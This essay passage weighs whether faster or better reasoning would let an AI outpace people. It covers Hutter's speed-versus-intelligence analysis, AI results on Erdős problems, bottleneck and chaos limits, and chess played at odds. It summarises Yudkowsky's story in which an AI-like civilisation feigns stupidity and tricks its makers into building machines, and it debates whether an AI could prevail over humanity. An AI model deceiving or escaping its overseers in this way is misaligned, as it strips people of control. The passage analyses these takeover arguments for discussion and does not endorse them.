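In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tries to separate speed from intelligence by asking what speeds up. He begins with an agent and its whole world speeding up at the same rate. Nothing changes for anyone inside that world, so they could not detect the speedup. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information per thought. If only its surroundings speed up, its decisions become better informed but less carefully considered. The Linear A scholar is an extreme case of a fast agent in a slow world, with centuries to think and no new inscriptions to study.

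Hutter also considered using the extra computing power to add individuals. Each would be as limited as before, but the society might invent more in a year. He saw no clear sign that decisions become more intelligent as more people take part.

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave every possible agent a score between 0 and 1 for its expected success across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. By this definition, extra speed makes an agent more intelligent only if it helps the agent achieve more. Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

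A mind measured by a score with a maximum could run out of room to improve. In noughts and crosses, a player who has learned perfect play cannot get better, and thinking faster only lets them move sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take more computation than anyone could carry out. The real world is much more complex than chess. Hutter doubted that people are close to the maximum there, but he could not rule it out. If they are, even an enormously fast AI would differ from people mainly in speed and information, and people could understand what it did by recording it and replaying it slowly.

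The scale also affects how large a difference looks. If one chess program scores 0.99 out of 1 and another scores 0.999, the second is less than 1% better on that scale. Hutter notes that a different scale, 1 ÷ (1 − score), would rank all agents in the same order but give these programs scores of 100 and 1,000. He found the original scale more plausible, because a tiny rise in the score seems to be only a tiny gain in intelligence. A claim that an AI is ten times as intelligent as a person therefore means little until someone says which scale it uses and what the extra intelligence enables the AI to do.

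Hutter concluded that there is no sharp boundary between speed and intelligence, because the value of speed depends on the method. Some programs keep finding better answers the longer they run, while others level off. KataGo, the Go program with the blind spot, levelled off. It still lost most of its games to the attacker even with an enormous search before every move.

### Why extra thinking buys less and less

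A method that keeps improving may still improve very slowly, because the difficulty of many problems grows much faster than their size. Computer scientists describe this growth by how the number of steps increases with the size of the problem, n.

| Steps needed | With 100 times the speed | With 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n | a problem 100 times as large | a problem 1,000,000 times as large |
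| n² | 10 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | about 7 more items | about 20 more items |

The best-known example of a hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Twenty cities allow about 61 million billion different trips, so a computer that checks a billion trips a second needs nearly two years to check them all. A computer a million times faster could manage only 24 cities in the same time. But in 1962 researchers published a method that reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities, and with it the slower computer could solve the 20-city problem in under a second. Given enough memory, it could solve a 44-city problem in two years, so the better method helps far more here than a million-fold speedup.

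Some critics conclude that superhuman AI would change little. They argue that most important problems are of this hard kind, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and the small extra reward makes little difference in the long run. The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of two is about 70% of two.

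Gwern disputes nearly every step. The steep growth rates usually apply to finding an exact answer in the worst case, which people rarely need. For example, researchers have found the shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. The growth rates also don't account for how fast each step runs or how much hardware the agent can obtain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that to defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave people, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

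Most of these ways around hard problems rely on better methods rather than longer calculations. They weaken the claim that hard problems will hold AI back, but they also suggest that a mind that never finds a better method would gain little from extra time. A thousand years of thinking helps an agent most if it spends some of that time improving how it works.

Gwern also replies that a small advantage can have large effects. An agent with a 51% chance of winning each of 1,000 separate, equally important deals has about a 73% chance of winning most of them. With 10,000 deals, the chance rises to about 98%. Hutter likewise suggested that a tiny lead on his scale could decide who survives, much as a split second can decide a race, though he called the comparison "an admittedly weak analogy". *How smart could a superintelligence get?* goes further, claiming that small intellectual advantages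 can compound extremely quickly. How often they do depends on the contest, since a 1% advantage cannot add up over a single negotiation.

### Buying mathematical results

Mathematics offers some of the best evidence on what extra thinking can achieve, because an AI can work on a proof without waiting for anyone, and a computer can check the result. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of which were open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a first test in which five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

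GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Later attempts make luck an unlikely explanation, although it could easily account for a difference of two. Epoch AI ran Astra on these two problems ten times in all, sometimes with a different setup, and it solved them every time for less than $300. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the other four models, failed on both despite doing more thinking. It cost about half as much per token as Astra, so its $300 paid for more than twice as many tokens as Astra had used to solve either problem in the first test.

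Adamczewski and Bloom then tried Astra with larger budgets and repeated attempts. Across all the attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. After mathematicians had failed to settle this for 95 years, Astra found a way to construct sets that violate the conjecture. The quicker of its two successful attempts took 27 hours.

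More spending solved more problems, but each additional one cost more. The first test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three further problems cost about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts account for only about $4,600 of the total, and nearly all the rest went on failed attempts. Repetition also produced some new ideas. Bloom's first impression was that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contained three.

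The 172 failures could mean that Astra was in the dog's position on the other 56 problems, or only that it needed more attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, 172 failures in a row would make a chance above 1.7% unlikely. But even at 1.7%, Astra would need about 40 attempts at a problem to have an even chance of solving it, and no problem got more than five. Some attempts may also have failed because Astra had trouble writing a correct argument in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom did not systematically measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget, so their results don't show how much a hundred times more thinking would help.

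A better model soon achieved more than the extra spending had. In January 2026, AI systems had succeeded in only 1% to 2% of recorded attempts at Erdős problems, mostly easier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 difficult ones as solved. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month of work by a model not yet available to the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were given, using on average the equivalent of about three hours' reasoning by a public model. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

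The comparison with Astra is not exact. OpenAI didn't require a Lean proof for every problem, and only 127 of the 372 solutions came with one. The three-hour average covers only the problems the model solved, not the thousands it failed to solve. Training the better model also presumably took a great deal of computation. Still, it seems to have solved in a few hours problems on which Epoch AI had spent tens of thousands of dollars running Astra.

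Far more thinking may help when a solution is already close. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Business Today, citing The Guardian, reports that the effort used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, which is 50,000 times Epoch AI's budget for one problem. If all the systems ran throughout, they did about a century of work in under four days. But Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already been working on the problem with AI tools. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the route the two of them had been following.

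## What a fast thinker still has to wait for

Unlike a mathematician working on a proof, a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a diplomat for a foreign ministry to reply. Premise 4 holds that an AI that thinks faster than people would still have an advantage despite such waits. One defence of the premise is that a good enough thinker learns so much from each observation that it seldom has to wait for the next one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a short story.

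### One frame every ten years

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy start to brighten and dim, one star per second, timed so that the changes reach Earth in sequence. Each change carries one bit. After seven weeks people have received about half a megabyte, in a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, and then the changes stop for ten years.

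Scientists spend those years on the grid. Neighbouring cells resemble each other, like neighbouring points in a photograph, and two explanations remain. The grid may be a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may come from a cellular automaton, a simple rule that updates each cell according to its neighbours. To rule out theories that fit only what people have already seen, the scientists show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The early part of the second grid shows that the automaton theories are wrong and that the objects are moving. The third grid shows how their motion changes, which forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

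The alien senders turn out to be powerful but not very bright, and they are probably running the human universe on one of their computers. People pretend to be stupid, talk their way on to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and send designs to their laboratories. They then trick an alien into mixing the contents of some vials, and the mixture starts building machines for them. Counted from the aliens' first attempts at conversation, all this takes three days of alien time and half a billion years of human time, a ratio of about 60 billion. At that ratio, the ten human years between frames last five milliseconds for the aliens.

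The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers. As an argument, the story has three steps:

1. A civilisation of very able people could work out an unfamiliar physics from a few frames of data, given ten years to study each one.
2. An AI that thinks fast enough would have as much time between observations as that civilisation has.
3. The AI could therefore learn what it needs from very little data and act before its makers noticed.

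Step 2 needs an enormous speedup. The speedup in the story is 60,000 times the million-fold one Vinge imagined, and today's leading models write only 10 or 20 times as fast as a person speaks. Step 1 depends on Yudkowsky's decisions to make the alien physics simple enough to infer and to put the right clues in the frames. Even in the story, the humans get much of what they know from experiments the aliens have already done, and they can't build anything until an alien mixes the vials.

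Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, use evidence far less efficiently than theory allows. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one explanation from about a million equally likely ones. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data, covers every theory that a computer program can express. Each theory starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its program, and is dropped if its predictions fail. No real machine could check infinitely many programs, but human scientists fall far short of the ideal because they seldom compare more than a handful of theories.

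Yudkowsky then claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis. He added that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

### What three frames of an apple leave open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Titotal accepts that an ideal reasoner would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image will have moved further than points near the edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. Two positions give a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing.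 But later frames soon repeat mostly the same information, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

Knowing how the apple moves does not settle why. The ground might exert a constant pull on everything above it. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. Objects might have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground, or they might accelerate whenever nothing stops them. Newton's explanation, that all masses attract each other, requires an object outside the picture that is some 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple and whose centre is millions of times further away than anything in view. A reasoner that prefers simple theories would have little reason to favour Newton's.

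Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why more thought does not help here. For any two theories A and B:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if A is true ÷ chance of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same fall, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Thinking longer might reveal that one theory is simpler than it looked, or that the two make different predictions about some detail of the video that nobody had noticed. Once the reasoner has exhausted both possibilities, it has to wait for different data.

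One way to test Newton's theory is to see whether two apples pull on each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart:

force = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

With no other forces acting, each apple would move a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If one pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, the movement is about 750,000 times too small to see. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force than the gravity between the apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed balls weighing some 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal points out that such an experiment has to be done deliberately.

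Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers had evidence from the orbit of Mercury, which departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. They later used a solar eclipse to confirm that the sun bends passing starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal also admits that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass came from computer graphics projects. Their code contains neither theory of gravity, so no reasoner could have deduced from the pictures that either one governs the world shown.

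Several people defended Yudkowsky in the discussion under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. One argued that Einstein's equations are about as simple as Newton's for someone who knows the mathematics of curved space well, so an ideal reasoner would keep both theories in mind. titotal agreed that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but said that three frames of an apple contain none of that information. The defender then said he was deliberately not defending the claim about three frames.

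Another commenter argued that a few images should be more than enough to find the basic laws of physics, because a program stating those laws might take less than a kilobyte and the images supply megabytes. The reply was that a theory of the video must also account for the camera, the planet and the existence of apples, which take far more bits to describe than the law of gravity. A learner that prefers short programs might therefore settle on the wrong laws if those laws made the rest of the description shorter.

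Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, which is true for any reasoner that considers every possible theory. But an agent needs some reason to believe a theory over its rivals before acting on it.

### An AI that has read the textbooks

As titotal concedes, the apple example is a poor model of a real AI's situation. A language model begins with textbooks that describe Cavendish's balance and the orbit of Mercury, so it doesn't have to derive gravity from an apple. A better test of Yudkowsky's point is whether a superhuman thinker could find important things in evidence people already have.

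Astronomers work out what a star is made of from its light, and find planets from slight, regular dips in a star's brightness. One of titotal's commenters gave these as examples of how much a good reasoner can learn from limited data. titotal answered that astronomers can interpret starlight only because other people had done experiments on Earth to learn how matter emits and absorbs light. Both are right. An experiment in one field can answer questions in many others, and an agent that remembers all published science is well placed to spot such connections. But it can only use experiments that somebody has already done, and many questions need new ones.

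### How waiting caps the gain

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose that a share f of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on waiting, and that an AI does the thinking s times as fast. Then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. Suppose a two-year project consists of one year of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks 100 times as fast, the thinking takes less than four days, but the waiting still takes a year. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave that year of waiting, so the project can never go more than twice as fast.

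| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

As thinking gets faster, the share of time spent waiting soon matters more than the exact speed of thought for most of the projects in the table. Whether an AI could ever think a million times as fast as a person therefore makes little difference to how long a drug trial takes.

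The formula applies to a single project. An agent waiting for one experiment can work on something else, so it may complete more projects in a year even if none of them finishes sooner. It can also prepare for whatever answer comes back. Suppose a negotiator asks for a week to consult her board. In that week, an agent with a speedup factor of 100 can do almost two years' worth of thinking about how to reply to anything the board might say, though it may run out of useful things to think about well before the week ends.

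### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he argues against a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story. A superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within a few hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later, a courier brings it proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better ones. Kelly thinks very little would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

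His main reason is that scientists haven't yet collected many of the necessary facts. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking hard about it. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer could simulate a cell much faster than a real one grows, but checking the simulation against real cells would still take as long as those cells take to grow.

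Kelly makes a strong case against overnight transformation, but his advice to relax has weaker support because he never estimates how much research time is spent waiting. He agrees that AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time in some field, his argument still allows progress there to be ten times as fast.

His example of protein folding also supports both sides. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It does by computation what often took months in a laboratory, but it learned to do so from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring.

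In a later essay, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon, the last being that superintelligence could solve most human problems. He wrote that none of the five had any evidence yet. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that clever people fall for thinkism because they credit their own success to their intelligence. That may explain why some people believe in thinkism, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

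### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sought a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when a factory is short of machines. Amodei wants people to ask the same about extra intelligence, and he suggests five things that could limit how much it adds.

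| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Tests in a dish that replace tests on animals |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the collider results to choose between theories | Building a bigger collider sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | Very little, in general |
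| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better-run trials, or science that makes some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to hold an AI back severely at first and less later, as it finds ways round them. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

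If the discovery could have been made at any point in all that time, Yudkowsky is right that people overlook much of what they could learn from their evidence. But biologists needed experiments during those years to establish that the strange repeats in bacterial DNA were part of an immune system. The important clue is also easy to pick out afterwards, when people have forgotten the oddities that led nowhere. Amodei's factor of ten is an informed guess by a former biologist whose company sells AI.

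Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. A commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but an agent that removes one bottleneck will usually run into the next. For example, cutting an animal experiment from a year to a week doesn't shorten a three-year clinical trial.

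### Fewer and better experiments

The best reply to Kelly is that a better thinker can choose experiments that shorten the waiting, which the table above treats as fixed. Amodei mentions this only in a footnote, but a simple example shows how much time it can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month.

A researcher who tests one chemical at a time could need 1,023 months, or 85 years. A better researcher tests a mixture of half the chemicals. If the bacteria die, the right chemical is in that half, and if they live, it is in the other. Each month halves the number of candidates, so ten months are enough.

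An even better researcher numbers the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. She prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit, and puts a chemical into a mixture if the corresponding digit of its number is 1. She tests all ten mixtures at the same time, and after one month the pattern of dead and living bacteria gives the binary number of the right chemical.

Better thinking has cut the wait from 85 years to a month, though the bacteria grow no faster. The wait can't be shorter than a month because one test takes that long. Finding the right chemical also still takes at least ten yes-or-no results, because each result can at best halve the possibilities, as in Yudkowsky's limit. The method depends on knowing that exactly one chemical works and that mixing the chemicals does no harm. In much of biology, researchers know neither, and they need the results of the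 first experiment to design the second.

### Why chaos limits prediction

An agent that could predict the results of its actions would have less need to try them out. For some systems no amount of thinking makes this possible. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, then

days until the forecast fails = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

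Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that thermometers are accurate to a hundredth of a degree, and that a forecast is useless once it is wrong by ten degrees. The error reaches ten degrees after growing 1,000-fold, which takes about ten doublings, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. With thermometers 1,000 times as accurate, it lasts about 40 days. To forecast a whole year ahead, someone would have to measure the starting temperature to about 54 decimal places.

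The formula does not include speed of thought. A faster forecaster can use a more detailed model, but once the model is good enough, measurement limits how far ahead it can predict. Amodei concludes that even an extremely powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now. If history is chaotic in this sense, as Kahneman and Klein's example of the three dictators suggests, a superhuman strategist could not reliably plan decades of politics in advance.

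But an agent can often do without long forecasts. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will be leaning a minute from now, yet people keep brooms upright by watching them and making small corrections. A strategist can handle events in a similar way, and fast thought may help it react sooner. It then depends on a steady supply of new observations, which arrive only as fast as events happen. Averages can also be predictable when single events are not, and insurers rely on this.

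### Proofs and enzymes in 2026

If waiting is what limits AI, it should progress fastest in fields that require the least waiting. Mathematics requires almost none, and on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model to which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company had earlier claimed more than 100 solutions to long-standing problems in less than a month of training. One manuscript claims to settle the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

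Nobody has independently verified the whole collection. The day after releasing it, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

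A computer check doesn't remove every doubt either. OpenAI spent 17 hours putting its Navier–Stokes solution into Lean and checking it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof contains a genuine solution. Human review is therefore the slow step in this work, though a mathematician, unlike a biologist, can find an error such as a wrong sign by reading.

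Anthropic's enzyme discovery of September 2026 involved both thinking and waiting. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats, much like those in CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside the genes for an enzyme and an unknown protein.

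If the expert would have needed three months, the search was about 100 times as fast in calendar time. As with the Bun port, the speed came from running many agents at once. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked a combined total of almost 20,000 hours, or ten working years, so each agent did far less per hour than the expert would have.

Human scientists then did the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the results early and says that the system's function is still unknown. Other scientists had already described the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the wider system. That claim is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a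 scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre, a University of Copenhagen biologist, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, a Turkish report on the same story, adds that the team had studied the system for four years but had not yet published its findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists could not see that input.

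The ratio of four years to 21 hours doesn't measure a speedup, because the Copenhagen team was studying the system and related molecules, while Claude's agents only had to find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the search is a good example of Yudkowsky's moral, because the repeats were in a database that anyone could have examined. If Mestre's suspicion is right, some of Claude's speed came from years of work people had already done. Either way, scientists have to run experiments on living cells to learn what the system does, and any treatment based on it would then need clinical trials.

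### From more code to more software

Writing software involves little waiting for natural processes but a good deal of waiting for people and other programs. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

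The bottleneck formula gives a possible explanation. If coding had taken about 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the time might go on deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. But 2.8 times as much code is not necessarily 2.8 times as much useful work, and some of the extra code may have gone into projects that nobody finished.

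AI companies would notice such a gap in their own research, where people often have to wait for a model to train before they know whether a new idea works. Anthropic, whose engineers use Claude heavily, has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress. If training runs and other waiting take up more than half of the company's research time, faster thinking alone could not have doubled the pace. But the result would be the same if Claude did not yet save its researchers much thinking.

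## Whether better reasoning wins contests

Suppose an agent does come to reason better than any human. According to premise 5, it would then prevail over people who outnumber it and own the factories, power stations and armies. Whether it would depends partly on the contest, because extra skill has no effect on the result in some games and almost completely determines it in others.

### From noughts and crosses to war

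In noughts and crosses, perfect play is so easy to learn that a bright child can hold any opponent to a draw. Chess has many levels of skill between a beginner and the best programs, and players at each level usually beat those below. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use to measure these levels. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

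A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives a rating of 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and about 3,549 for the program Stockfish 14. By the formula, Stockfish would take 98% of the points against Carlsen. An amateur with a rating of 1,100 could expect about one point in 1.3 million games against it, although such estimates are crude when the difference is so large.

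Poker adds luck and hidden cards. Suppose the better of two players gains an average of five minimum bets per 100 hands, while luck typically moves the result over those hands by about 90 minimum bets in either direction. Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, had roughly that five-bet edge.

| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead | Rating lead with the same expected score |
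|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | about 15 points |
| 10,000 | 71% | about 155 points |
| 100,000 | 96% | about 550 points |

The same skill has almost no effect on the result of one evening's play but nearly decides the result over 100,000 hands. How much skill matters therefore depends on how many decisions the players make, as well as on the depth of the game and how much luck and hidden information it involves.

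War has all of these features, and the two sides rarely start with equal resources. A war includes thousands of decisions, so a commander with better judgment has many chances to benefit from it. But one storm or one death can outweigh most of those decisions, and the loser may never be able to fight again. In politics, people can also change the rules, switch sides or refuse to take part.

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, disagreed about how much greater intelligence would help in the real world. One compared people there to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess, and another thought that even a small lead in intelligence would probably be decisive. A third replied that acting in the world is like trying to control the weather, so greater intelligence might help only on average over a long time and make little difference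 in a single struggle for power. The poker figures support the third commenter about a single gamble, but an agent that can choose its moments might make thousands of small bets before it risks a large one.

### Chess without a piece

Chess players have long offset differences in skill with differences in resources by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. titotal used this practice to answer Robert Miles, who had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster and argued that the weaker side cannot expect to win.

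With a rating of about 1,100, titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen. When Stockfish was missing two bishops, each side won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get a win. titotal tried to swap pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, titotal began the games without Stockfish's queen with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had swapped off all their bishops and knights, the lead would be 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish would have few pieces left to set traps with.

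Several commenters objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It plays as if the other player will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a perfect player would avoid. One commenter compared it to an AI that never sends a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are clever enough to see what the design would do.

Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by self-play, to play against people at odds. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes how quickly it improved. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played an early version that started without a knight, and he won six games and lost two. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, won one and lost six against a version whose network was trained specially for odds. The new version was better at exploiting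 the mistakes that real opponents make, as Nelson had exploited those of the continental navies.

Leela usually spent only a second or two on each move, so the table gives the time that its opponents had.

| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Opponent | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, early 2025 | 8.5 of 9 (94%) |
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 of 18 (83%) |
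| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166, November 2025 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 14 of 34 (41%) |

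The human's thinking time made a large difference. Caruana, one of the best players in the world, got only one draw in nine fast games. Benjamin has a much lower rating, but with an hour for each game he won two, lost one and drew five, according to the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Lenderman's result, from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), falls between the two.

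The rook games allow a rough estimate of how much extra time helped Leela's opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that Leela played like someone rated 2,909 in the fast games and 2,321 in the slow ones, a difference of about 600 points. In a 60-move game, its opponents had two hours each in the slow games instead of five minutes, 24 times as long, so each doubling of their time gained them about 130 points. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the players in the slow games were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been stronger than their ratings. Even so, the result favours the argument from time and experience, in which the AI would have the extra time.

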